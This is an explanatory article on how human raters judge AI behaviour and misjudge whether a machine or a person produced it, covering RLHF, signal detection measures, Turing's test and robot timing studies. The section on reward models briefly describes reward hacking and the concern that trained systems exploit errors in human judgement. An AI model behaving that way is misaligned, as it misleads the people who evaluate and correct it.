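# Human feedback on AI systems and the misjudging of whether behaviour comes from a machine or a person

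## What raters are asked, and how a mistaken judgement of origin is measured

Human feedback means the ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations that people give to evaluate or train an AI system. A rater is a person who judges the system's behaviour, such as a contractor who compares two chatbot answers, a volunteer who watches a robot arm in a laboratory, or an owner who tells a household robot where the plates go.

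Developers and researchers use these verdicts to measure systems and to train them. To measure a system, a team asks people which of two systems answers better, or how natural a synthetic voice sounds, and publishes the result as a finding about the system. During training, a learning procedure adjusts the system so that its output gets better verdicts.

Raters' verdicts often depend partly on who or what they believe produced the behaviour, although both uses assume that a verdict concerns the behaviour itself. People infer origin from cues such as the timing of a response, the smoothness of a movement, the look of a body or a warm first-person style, and these cues can mislead them. Their belief about origin can then change how highly they value the same behaviour.

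### How comparisons become a training signal

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. A designer has to write the rule that assigns the reward, which is hard. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difficulty with a robot that helps around the house and a car in a busy city. A badly chosen rule can lead to reward hacking, in which the system scores well without doing what the designer intended. In one of their examples, an agent leaves a game early to avoid negative rewards.

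Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the handwritten rule with people's verdicts. In its common form it has three steps:

1. Raters see pairs of behaviours, such as two answers to one question, and choose the better of each pair.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives any behaviour a score and predicts from the scores which behaviour raters would choose.
3. The system trains against the reward model, producing new behaviour and shifting towards whatever scores highly.

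The usual link between scores and choices in the second step is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives behaviour A the score r_A and behaviour B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, so adding five points to both scores changes nothing. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters chose A over B 70% of the time, the best-fitting lead is about 0.85 points.

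The formula contains no term for the rater's reason. A preference for A because it is more accurate counts the same as a preference for A because it seems to come from a person. Whether the second kind changes the trained system depends on how it is spread over the comparisons. This matters more because a limited number of verdicts affects a great deal of behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from episodes people have labelled, and the system can then be trained on episodes nobody has looked at. They also describe a dispute over how far RLHF aligns a system with what people want, including the worry that the system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

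Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and found a much wider range of feedback than choosing between pairs, including demonstrations, corrections, spoken comments and implicit signals such as facial expressions. For example, a household robot's owner who winces at a jerky movement has given feedback without answering any question. They also argue that current methods often leave out the context of feedback, such as the person's background, knowledge or tiredness. The person's belief about whether a machine or a human produced the behaviour is plausibly part of that context.

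### Origin, agency and quality

A rater who reads a letter of condolence on a screen can make three different judgements about it. An origin judgement is the rater's verdict on whether a person or a language model wrote the letter, which is a matter of fact. An agency attribution is the belief that whatever wrote it has intentions or feelings. A quality judgement is about how good the letter is, and this is usually all the developer wanted to know. Raters easily shift from one of these questions to another, and some well-known experiments encourage them to.

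In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) deliberately replaced the question whether machines can think, which he found too vague to discuss, with an "imitation game". In the opening version, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which, while the man tries to cause a wrong answer. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The game in effect uses a judgement of origin to settle a question about minds. Later Turing tests, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by behaviour alone, descend from it.

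In Turing's test, the players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that tone of voice doesn't give them away, and the interrogator can neither see nor touch them. The interrogator can still judge by timing and mistakes, but Turing expected a well-programmed machine to fake both. He answered the objection that perfect arithmetic would expose the machine by saying that it would make errors on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is too low by 100.

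Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Judges in a 2026 Turing test went further and chose a chatbot as the human. Turing knew the objection that a machine might produce the right words and feel nothing. He answered that nobody can inspect another person's thoughts either, and that we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". That is a fair reply to someone who demands certainty only about machines, but the interrogator's guess about origin still does not measure agency, since it may rest on a typing delay.

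People also attribute agency when they have no doubt about what they are looking at. The classic demonstration is a film of about two and a half minutes that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made at Smith College and described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the shapes from cardboard and moved them a short distance between exposures. They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women.

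The 34 women in the first group were told only to "write down what happened in the picture". One described it almost entirely in geometric terms, though even she ended by calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a girl, who hides in a room and then escapes with the second man. Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 of them described the large triangle as, for example, aggressive, mean or bullying. Their agreement shows how much the movements constrained the story, but it isn't evidence of spontaneous attribution, because the instructions had already told them to treat the shapes as persons.

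Heider and Simmel's analysis of how these impressions arise is directly relevant to robots and game characters. When the large triangle reaches the small one and stops, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large one hit the small one. When the film is run backwards, the small triangle appears to hit the large one. Viewers always saw the shapes move the door, never the door move the shapes. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, in which the shapes move on their own but the door moves only when a shape touches it. When two shapes move in single file, viewers may see the front one leading or the rear one chasing, depending on what happened earlier. Timing, self-started movement and context were enough to suggest a motive, even though the shapes had no faces or voices.

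Probably none of these viewers believed a cardboard triangle was a person. People moved it by hand, but the viewers who told stories about it attributed the anger to the triangle. So a rater who says that a robot "wanted" the cup is not necessarily claiming that a person is controlling it, and recording such language does not measure a judgement of origin. Heider and Simmel studied only how responses depended on the display, not whether they were correct. A judgement of origin has a right answer, so researchers can count mistakes.

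### A false belief, and what a belief does to a verdict

Two things can go wrong when origin affects a rating. The first is that a cue leads the rater to a false belief about who produced the behaviour. This depends on cue validity, which is how well the cue separates people from machines. For example, stilted phrasing may have been a valid sign of machine text at one time, and raters may have kept relying on it a few years later when it had become worthless.

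In the second case, a rater's belief about origin changes her verdict on quality, and that belief may be true. A rater who learns that a program wrote a poem, and then marks down lines she admired a minute earlier, has made no mistake about origin. A rater can also mistake a machine's poem for a person's without this affecting her judgement of its quality.

To study false beliefs about origin, researchers withhold the origin and ask raters to guess it. To study how beliefs about origin influence judgements of quality, they run a separate experiment in which they keep the material the same and change only the origin label, which says whether a person or a machine produced it. The resulting change in the verdict is the label effect. A correlation between "seems human" and "is good" is not enough to show this influence, because readers may like warm prose for its own sake and also take warmth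 as a sign of a human writer.

Whether a label effect counts as an error depends on the task. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it is reasonable to care whether someone meant an apology or a condolence letter. People may also want a machine to behave differently from how they do themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which people often did not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer a machine to adopt. A study can measure a difference in ratings between labels, but calling that difference a bias requires a further argument about what the rating was for.

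### Measuring a rater's discrimination and lean

Percentage correct, the obvious score for origin judgements, mixes a rater's ability to tell people from machines with the rater's tendency to answer "human". Psychologists have long separated the two with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory through an internal impression that varies from item to item, which here is how human the item seems. Items from people produce one spread of impressions and items from machines another. The rater answers "human" whenever the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion.

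Sensitivity is the distance between the two spreads. Response bias is the rater's general lean towards one answer, which follows from where the threshold sits. To compute them, let H be the share of human items that the rater calls human, and F the share of machine items that the rater calls human. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

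d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A d′ of zero means that the rater cannot tell machine items from human ones. A negative d′ means that machine items pass for human more often than human items do. A negative c means that the rater leans towards answering "human", and a positive c means that the rater leans towards "machine".

Suppose a rater calls 80% of human items and 60% of machine items human. Since z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(60%) about 0.25, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 and c is −(0.84 + 0.25)/2, or about −0.55. This rater is weak at telling human items from machine items and clearly leans towards answering "human". The table compares this rater with five others, all invented and each judging equal numbers of human and machine items.

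| Human items called human (H) | Machine items called human (F) | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| 40% | 20% | 60% | 0.59 | +0.55 |
| 61.6% | 38.4% | 61.6% | 0.59 | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 | −0.84 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.26 |

The raters in the top two rows have the same accuracy and sensitivity, but one judges three times as many machine items to be human. Removing the lean, as in the third row, improves accuracy by less than two points. The percentage correct therefore shows almost none of the difference between these three raters.

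Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is free of response bias only if both underlying distributions are normal and equally wide, which researchers cannot test from yes-or-no answers alone. Small differences in d′ between studies therefore deserve little weight.

The form of the question also affects the measurement. In Turing's game, a judge meets one person and one machine and must say which is which. The judge has no threshold to set, so the percentage correct measures sensitivity directly as long as the judge favours neither position in advance. Under the same assumptions, the rater with a d′ of 0.59 would pick out the human in about 66% of such pairs, and Turing's 70% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74. In many recent papers, "forced choice" means a task that presents one item at a time with two possible answers. In signal detection theory that is a yes-or-no task, and a bias towards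 one answer can distort the result.

### What accuracy at chance can hide

The fourth and fifth rows of the table both show 50% correct. A rater who tosses a coin errs in both directions, while one who says "human" four times in five makes most of her errors on machine items. If other raters share her bias, adding them to a panel that decides by majority vote makes it misjudge even more machine items. A panel of eleven such raters, judging independently, would call about 99% of both the machine and the human items human.

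In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 50 British listeners single sentences from 40 human speakers and from 40 artificial copies of the same voices, each made from about four minutes of recordings. Listeners called 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones human, so 52% of their answers were correct. They could hardly tell clones from people, with an average d′ of 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. They also leaned towards answering "human" for both kinds of voice, with an average c of −0.29, clearly below zero.

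Listeners also agreed to some extent about which voices sounded real. Lavan and colleagues report a reliability above 0.73 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) for their ratings. That figure describes averages over the whole group, and with 50 listeners it is compatible with a correlation of only about 0.05 between any two of them. But developers commonly use averages. Averaging removes the noise particular to each listener and keeps what the listeners have in common, including any shared impression unrelated to the voice's true origin.

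H also depends on the other recordings in the test. In a parallel experiment, the team played the same 40 human recordings to another 50 listeners, this time among less convincing artificial voices that copied no particular speaker. These listeners called 81% of the human voices human, compared with 62% in the other experiment. Lavan and colleagues suggest that real voices sound more real among obvious fakes, and that good fakes make people doubt their own judgement. Either way, a rate of "human" verdicts is hard to interpret without knowing what else the raters heard. The team had also edited breaths, clicks and hesitations out of all the recordings, which may have removed some of the cues that usually identify a live speaker.

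Viewers can do worse than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) compared people with exceptional face recognition to two groups of ordinary viewers. The ordinary viewers identified only 30% and 31% of synthetic faces as synthetic, with an average d′ of −0.47 and −0.49. The exceptional group's d′ was 0.02, which is almost no discrimination. This study treats the synthetic face as the signal, whereas *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) treats the human face or voice as the signal, as H and F do above. Swapping the roles leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so readers comparing c across papers have to check which convention each one uses.

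A d′ reliably below zero means that viewers detect a real difference between the two kinds of face but read it the wrong way round, which is different from being unable to tell them apart. Pooling results across categories can hide this. *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) tested 37 children on four kinds of material and found an overall d′ of −0.077, close to zero. By category, the children were right about 54% of objects, 51% of artworks, 47% of texts and 43% of faces. They did modestly better than chance on objects and consistently worse than chance on texts and faces, and these results largely cancelled out in the pooled score.

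## A robot's timing taken as a sign of a human operator

Timing is one of the simplest cues a rater can use, since it needs no face, voice or words. *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022) tested how people interpret it. Participants pressed buttons alongside iCub, a humanoid robot, and then judged whether a person or a computer program had been operating it. They recognised the human operator more often than chance, but could not tell when the program was in control.

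Participants judged only who or what controlled iCub's button presses. The robot was beside them, so they did not have to decide whether it was human.

### Who was pressing the button

Ciardo and colleagues used a joint Simon task. In the ordinary Simon task, one person presses a left button for one colour and a right button for another, and tends to respond faster when the colour appears on the same side as the correct button. In the joint version, as Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* explains, one partner might respond only to a red square and the other only to a green one.

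The experiment worked as follows:

1. The team had earlier measured how quickly and how accurately people respond to what they see, and had built an average human profile from the results.
2. Two participants sat in separate rooms, each with an iCub as partner.
3. In one condition, each robot's button presses came from the participant in the other room. In the other condition, a program chose the robot's responses by slightly varying the average human profile.
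4. After 100 trials, participants said whether a person or a program had controlled their partner.

Ciardo describes the program this way in *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, an announcement from the Italian Institute of Technology, where the team works. Popular Science reports instead that the program adjusted to the human teammate's response times, but Ciardo's own account is safer to rely on. Wykowska, who leads the group, adds that participants had only the timing of the button presses to judge by.

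The program's reaction times varied by an amount within the human range, but they were distributed differently. People's reaction times usually cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow responses. Suppose an operator's presses have such a tail, with a mean of 400 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100. A program could match that mean and standard deviation by picking times evenly between about 227 and 573 milliseconds. The operator would take longer than 600 milliseconds on perhaps four or five presses in 100, while the program never would. A participant busy with her own button would have to notice that those few slow presses were missing, which is much harder than catching a robot that always waited exactly 400 milliseconds.

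Ciardo and colleagues suggest that people may use the range of variability in a robot's timing as a hint of humanness. If so, people are relying on a weak cue, because a programmer can easily add random variation to the timing.

### Why range is the likelier cue

An earlier experiment supports this reading, because its programmed robot's timing never varied. Wykowska, Kajopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Humans are Well Tuned to Detecting Agents Among Non-agents*, placed two robotic arms under a picture of a human face. After a beep, one arm pointed left or right. In programmed blocks of trials, the arm always started one second after the beep ended. In the other blocks, an experimenter in another room started it by pressing a key, after a delay that also averaged about a second but varied from trial to trial. The arm's movement was otherwise identical. Participants judged 64% of the blocks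 correctly.

The second experiment used a small humanoid robot called NAO and replaced the live experimenter with recorded human reaction times. Accuracy was 57%, still reliably above chance. Nobody was operating NAO in either condition, so a "correct" answer meant detecting that the timings had come from a person. The delays had an average standard deviation of 147 milliseconds in blocks where participants correctly recognised human timing, compared with 126 milliseconds in blocks where they mistook it for a program. Participants also tended to answer "human" when the delays were longer, apparently because they expected a program to be quick.

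The link between variability and the answer "human" is statistically weak in both experiments, and the second analysed only 16 people. Still, the results are consistent with each other. Participants often detected a program with no variation but failed to detect one with a human amount of variation in the wrong shape. This comparison is indirect because the experiments used different robots and tasks. A more direct test would change the range and shape of the variation separately within one task.

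### What passing the test means

Wells reports in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects* that people correctly identified what controlled iCub 50% of the time when it was a program and more than 50% of the time when it was a person. Wykowska told her that the robot had passed the test because participants could not tell whether a person or a program had generated its behaviour.

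In signal detection terms, Wells's figures mean that F, the share of machine trials judged human, was 50%, and that H, the share of human trials judged human, was higher. Sensitivity (d′) would then be above zero. If H were 60%, d′ would be about 0.25, and participants would have detected some difference between the person and the program, even though their judgements of the program were no better than guessing. Popular Science instead reports that people were wrong about the program more than half the time. If F and H were both 60%, d′ would be zero, and a bias towards answering "human" would explain the whole result.

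A small disagreement between two press reports therefore changes the conclusion. Ciardo and colleagues infer that participants were sensitive to humanness because they detected the human operator above chance. That inference requires comparing H with F, because a rater who always answered "human" would detect every human operator. If participants were sensitive to humanness, range cannot have been the only cue. They may have noticed something about the distribution's shape or how a live partner adjusts to the game.

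### What one button cannot show

A button press gives a rater very little to judge, and the institute's announcement limits the claim to "this specific task". Richer movement can reveal that a partner is a machine. *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* describes a mirror game in virtual reality in which participants moved together with a partner and correctly identified it as human or artificial in about 74% of interactions. They may have noticed that the artificial partner could not sustain rapid changes of velocity. Two participants were always right, but six were wrong in most of their interactions.

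People can also seem mechanical when others interact with them only through a machine. In *For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot*, participants interacted physically with human partners and a robot partner and could not tell them apart. Their ratings of both were spread almost evenly between "robot" and "human", perhaps because all contact went through a robotic interface. Ciardo's human operators were similarly limited, since their partners encountered them only as a robot pressing a button.

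Sometimes the presence of another person, rather than the machine's movement, leads people to think they are working with a human. *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction* describes an experiment by Reed and Peshkin with a two-handled crank that contained a hidden motor. Ten of 11 people who worked with the motor while a confederate of the experimenters was present thought they were working with another person. The confederate's presence gave them an obvious explanation for the forces they felt.

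Whether human-like timing is desirable depends on the robot's job. Wykowska told Wells that it might improve collaboration with a robot co-worker, but that a robot used purely as a tool in an operating theatre is safer when it is predictable. Raters who reward natural timing would encourage less predictable behaviour in the operating-theatre robot. Believing that a robot has a human operator may also change how people describe it. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, people credited a robot described as remote-controlled with more human-like traits than one described as autonomous, possibly because they had the operator in mind.

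### Too much variation in a handshake

More variation does not always make behaviour look more human. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes human variability as having its own structure, between overly rigid behaviour and noisy, unstable behaviour. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University used levels of noise as the measuring scale in a test of robotic handshakes.

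In this test, a person called the interrogator holds a robotic stylus that transmits the movements and forces of a handshake. Each trial consists of two handshakes, and the interrogator says which felt more human. A computer model produces one of them. The other combines a real person's handshake with random noise, and the researchers vary the proportion of noise from trial to trial. When there is little noise, the interrogator should usually choose the human handshake over a poor model's. As the noise increases, the interrogator chooses the model's handshake more often, until each is chosen half the time. If one model reaches that point at 20% noise and another only at 60%, the first is more human-like.

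Ten interrogators compared three models, called tit-for-tat, lambda and machine learning. The tit-for-tat and machine-learning models came out as the most human-like.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the iCub test. It measures how human-like a model feels instead of giving a pass or fail, and because the interrogator always compares two handshakes, a general tendency to answer "human" cannot distort the result. The scale depends on noise making a handshake feel less human in a regular way. The ranking covers only how the handshakes feel, so it does not show which model would be the better partner in a shared task.

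### Walking speed and credit for a mind

Observers seem to credit things that move at a normal human speed with more mind than things that move much faster or slower, which researchers call the timescale bias. The bias concerns the attribution of agency, so it can occur even when observers correctly judge whether the behaviour comes from a machine or a person.

Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, questioned whether "more mind" is the right description. They repeated the procedure of Morewedge and colleagues, who had reported the original bias. In a pilot study, 51 students watched videos of people walking along a busy pavement at about 1, 3.2 or 5 miles an hour, and rated each walker's capacity for 11 mental traits from 1 to 7. If a normal pace suggests more mind, it should raise ratings for unpleasant capacities such as deceptiveness as well as pleasant ones such as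 warmth, since both require a mind.

The normal-speed walkers scored higher on the positive traits (4.89) than the slow walkers (4.22) or the fast ones (4.68). They scored lower on the negative traits (4.34) than the slow walkers (4.67) or the fast ones (4.69). Hernandez and colleagues concluded that observers liked people who walked normally and that this liking influenced the rest of their ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect.

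The pilot provides only weak evidence for the negative half of this pattern. It measured just three negative traits, and students' ratings of them were not very consistent with one another. Ratings for deceptiveness hardly changed with speed, and most of the difference between slow and normal walkers came from irritability. The figure for fast walkers is also doubtful, because the paper's separate means for the three traits average 4.40, well below the 4.69 it reports. A larger study with 96 students used eight positive and eight negative traits and also asked how positively the students felt towards each walker. It found the same pattern, which was statistically accounted for by the students' general feelings towards the walkers.

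If the halo explanation holds for robots, a rater who calls a robot "intelligent" because it moves at a comfortable pace may be reporting little more than that she likes watching it. Every walker in these videos was a person, so the explanation still needs testing on machines.

### Sensitivity to movement as a measuring tool

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*, make use of people's sensitivity to human movement, which has so far looked mainly like a source of error. They argue that votes on chatbot answers vary with the voters' age, education and other background, whereas almost everyone can see whether a figure walks properly. Their evaluation, BioMotion Arena, therefore asks people to compare animations instead of texts.

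The animations are point-light figures, which show a body only as dots, mostly at the major joints. Viewers see a meaningless scatter of dots when the figure is still but recognize a person once it moves, and they readily notice small departures from normal movement.

A language model receives a request for an action, such as walking, bowing or rolling forward, sometimes with a specified mood, weight, sex or direction. It writes code that draws the action as moving dots. A rater then sees two models' animations side by side, without the models' names, and votes for one, a tie or "both are bad". Chen and colleagues collected more than 45,000 votes on 53 models from 53 participants.

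They used the votes to rank the models with Elo, the chess rating system, which is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of its comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%.

Over 90% of the models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, failed to produce even a basic human figure. When Chen and colleagues asked ten people to rate the three best models on a five-point scale, most ratings were three or lower.

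To check the votes, the team had two experts judge 150 sampled contests between OpenAI's o3 and two other models, without knowing which model had made which animation. The ordinary raters agreed with the experts in 84% to 89% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in about 95%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as a third judge, agreed with the ordinary raters in 83% to 87% of cases. Across models, BioMotion Arena scores correlated at 0.78 with scores in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers, and at 0.82 with scores on LiveCodeBench-Hard, a programming test with known correct answers.

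These figures show that the votes are far from random, but agreement among raters is poor evidence against a bias they all share. The experts had backgrounds in language models, not in human movement, and they watched the same dots with the same kind of visual system. Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty from affecting the votes, but not a shared preference for, say, a brisk pace. Chen and colleagues had a mathematical model of walking, fitted to data from 50 men and 50 women, that could have served as a standard, but the main text reports no comparison of the votes with it. Nor does the main text break the votes down by the raters' age, sex or education, although freedom from such differences is the main advantage they claim over text.

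Even so, their central argument holds for the task they set. Raters know that a program drew every figure, so they cannot mistake a machine's work for a person's, and the model's task was to produce a lifelike walk. The votes are less reliable as a measure of something else, such as general programming ability. For example, o3 came first on LiveCodeBench-Hard but did slightly less well in BioMotion Arena.

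## The same movement in different bodies and under different descriptions

In the iCub experiment, the robot's body stayed the same while the timing of its button presses changed. Other researchers have kept a movement the same and changed the body that performs it or what viewers believe about it. If viewers' judgements then change, the movement itself cannot be the reason.

### Telling viewers that moving dots came from a person

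Stanley, Gowen and Miall (2010), in *How instructions modify perception*, showed 14 students two-second clips of moving dots while scanning their brains. The dots came from 15 sensors on an actor who walked, kicked, threw, punched and lifted a box. To scramble the figure, the team changed where each dot started but kept its recorded path, so an elbow dot might start where a knee should be but still move like an elbow. They mixed true and random starting positions in different proportions to create six levels of scrambling, from a nearly meaningless cloud to a recognisable person.

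Before each clip, a letter on the screen told viewers that the dots were either a recording of a person or a computer-generated pattern. Viewers pressed one of four buttons to show how far they agreed with the letter, and the team converted the answers into the share of clips that viewers saw as a person moving. The same clips appeared after both letters, so any difference in that share came from the label. Experiments on written work use the same method with passages of text.

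Viewers saw a person in 57.7% of clips labelled as human and 49.6% of clips labelled as computer. With only 14 viewers, this eight-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.084). Scrambling had a much larger effect. Viewers saw a person in 19.5% of the most scrambled third of clips and 87.2% of the clearest third.

The label had a clear effect on the most scrambled clips (p = 0.012), no detectable effect on the middle ones and an uncertain effect on the clearest. The middle clips were the most ambiguous, since viewers saw a person in about half of them, so one might have expected the label to matter most there. A pilot study with 15 people had found a label effect at every level of scrambling. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the unusual scanner setting may explain the difference. The pattern also may not be stable, given how few viewers there were.

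The response buttons create another difficulty. A viewer who tends to agree with whatever she reads on the screen will give more "human" answers after the human label and fewer after the computer label, even if the label doesn't change what she sees. Asking her directly whether the dots looked like a person would have avoided this.

The brain scans suggest that the label affected more than which button viewers pressed. The human label produced more activity in the paracingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that other studies link to thinking about people's minds, although nobody had asked the viewers about intentions. One part of this region responded more to the human label at every level of scrambling. Another part was most active when the label and the picture conflicted, as when a shapeless cloud came with the human label. The computer label produced more activity in prefrontal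 and parietal areas, which Stanley and colleagues associate with analysing sequences and spatial patterns.

The team had also expected the human label to increase activity in the superior temporal sulcus, which responds to the sight of human movement, and in an area involved in performing actions. It found neither increase. The label may therefore have affected how viewers interpreted the dots more than how they detected human movement. This conclusion is tentative because a small study can easily miss an effect and each of these regions takes part in many kinds of task.

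Stanley and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which a label affected what people did. When people move an arm up and down while watching someone else's arm move from side to side, their own movement tends to drift sideways. The team showed two groups the same moving dot and found this drift in the group that believed the dot was a recording of a person, but not in the group that believed a computer had generated it. A habit of agreeing with the experimenter is a less likely explanation here, since nobody had asked the participants to drift.

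### Triangles and stick figures

In *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) found that a human appearance made viewers see more intention in some movements, as a human label might, and less in others.

They used 12 short animations in the tradition of Heider and Simmel's film, each showing a large red triangle and a small blue one. In four random animations, the triangles drift or bounce off walls. In four goal-directed ones, they dance, chase, fight or lead each other. In the remaining four, which this account calls social, one triangle seems to respond to the other's thoughts or feelings, for example by tricking or seducing it. They then replaced the triangles with smiling stick figures that followed exactly the same paths.

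Of 84 university students, 46 watched the triangles and 38 the stick figures, and all wrote down what happened in each animation. Trained coders scored the verbs for intention, from 0 for movement without purpose to 5 for one figure trying to influence the other's thoughts or feelings. Another group watched triangles named "Mr. X" and "Mr. Y", and a fourth watched the stick figures at a higher frame rate, which made them seem to move faster. The table gives the average scores.

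| Movement | Triangles called "figures" | Triangles called "Mr. X" and "Mr. Y" | Stick figures, about 10 frames a second | Stick figures, about 26 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.41 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 0.54 |
| Goal-directed | 2.24 | 2.51 | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| Social | 3.89 | 4.08 | 3.52 | 3.25 |

The stick figures at the original frame rate scored 1.07 points higher than the triangles called "figures" when the movement was random, and 0.37 points lower when it was social. The small difference for goal-directed movement could be due to chance. The paper gives a p-value of 0.1 for the social animations, but this looks like a misprint, since the test statistic corresponds to about 0.01.

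A human appearance does not always raise agency attribution, since the stick figures scored lower for at least one kind of movement. A ceiling on the scores can't explain this, because it could erase the stick figures' advantage but not reverse it. Averaged over all the animations, the stick figures scored higher (2.47 against 2.18), so a study that reported only this average would have seemed to confirm that a human appearance always raises attribution.

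Morales-Bader and colleagues suspect that the stick figures' faces lowered the scores. The figures kept the same smile while they tricked or surprised each other, and this mismatch may have distracted viewers from the movement. They did not test this, but propose doing so by removing the faces or giving the triangles the same ones. If they are right, a human figure with suitable expressions might not lower the scores.

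Some of the effect in random movement may come from vocabulary. Only 4 of the 46 students who watched triangles used human nouns in their descriptions, compared with 29 of the 38 who watched stick figures. Someone who has written "the man" may then choose a verb such as "looks for", which raises the intention score. When the researchers adjusted for human nouns, the difference in random movement disappeared and the one in social movement grew. The adjustment is hard to interpret, though, because seeing more intention may itself lead a viewer to choose a human noun.

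Calling the triangles "Mr. X" and "Mr. Y" raised the scores for random and goal-directed movement but had no reliable effect on the scores for social movement. The higher frame rate removed most of the stick figures' advantage in random movement, which is consistent with the timescale bias. The evidence for both results is weaker than for the comparison of shapes, because the researchers reused groups from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning new participants.

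Morales-Bader and colleagues conclude that movement is the main cue, and that viewers rely on shape, names and speed when the movement reveals little. Scores differ far more between kinds of movement than between figures, which supports the first conclusion. In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams (2021) also separate agency from appearance, but they do so through their definition, which counts a robot as a social agent because of how it acts towards others. They argue that a more human-like body or voice doesn't necessarily give a robot more social agency.

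### Gestures on seven avatars

The same problem arises when researchers test software that generates gestures for a virtual speaker to match a recording of speech. Raters watch an animated figure, or avatar, perform the gestures and judge how natural they look. In *Reality Check*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how far those judgements depend on the avatar.

The researchers took three 20-second monologues, each by a different actor recorded with motion capture, and had three recent systems generate new gestures from the speech. They then applied the captured and generated movements to seven avatars with the same underlying skeleton, so that each movement was identical, joint for joint, on all seven. The most detailed was a realistic reconstruction of a real man, called a Gaussian avatar after the rendering method. The others were a high-quality commercial character, a simpler and more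 stylised one, two plain body models (one with surface texture and one without), a mannequin and a stick figure.

Faces can affect ratings of gestures, so the team began with an experiment on 131 people who saw the high-quality commercial character with one of four faces: moving, still, blurred or covered by an opaque mask. The same gestures seemed to match the speech better when the face moved its lips and blinked than when it stayed still. The still face also made the character seem less human than the blurred or masked one did, which is consistent with Morales-Bader and colleagues' suspicion about the fixed smiles. Raters found the mask more distracting than the still or blurred face, so the team blurred the faces in the next experiment.

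In that experiment, 180 people each saw one avatar perform captured gestures, synthetic gestures and captured gestures from another part of the same actor's speech. They rated how human-like the movement was, how well it matched the speech, how well the gestures helped them understand, and how appealing and how eerie the character seemed.

Raters preferred captured movement to synthetic movement on every avatar, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the body. The next table gives the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings.

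| Rating | Gap on the Gaussian avatar | Gap on the stick figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness of the movement | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| Match between speech and gestures | 2.45 | 1.17 |
| Help with understanding | 1.81 | 0.75 |

On the usual reading of d, and assuming normally distributed ratings, a randomly chosen human-likeness rating of captured movement would exceed one of synthetic movement about 97% of the time on the Gaussian avatar and 73% on the stick figure. Du and colleagues asked how human the movement looked, not whether a person or a machine had produced it, so these figures don't measure how accurately people can judge its origin.

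Across all movements, raters judged the simpler commercial character's movement slightly more human-like than that of the more realistic, high-quality one. Synthetic gestures seemed eerier than captured ones on most avatars, but not on the simpler commercial character or the stick figure. Du and colleagues think human detail leads people to expect human movement, which makes flaws more noticeable and more unpleasant.

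Raters also misjudged the captured gestures taken from the wrong part of the speech. These were real human movement, and raters had been told to ignore the speech when judging human-likeness. They still rated these gestures less human-like than captured gestures that fitted the words and, on most avatars, no more human-like than synthetic ones. The instruction evidently did not stop raters from taking the speech into account.

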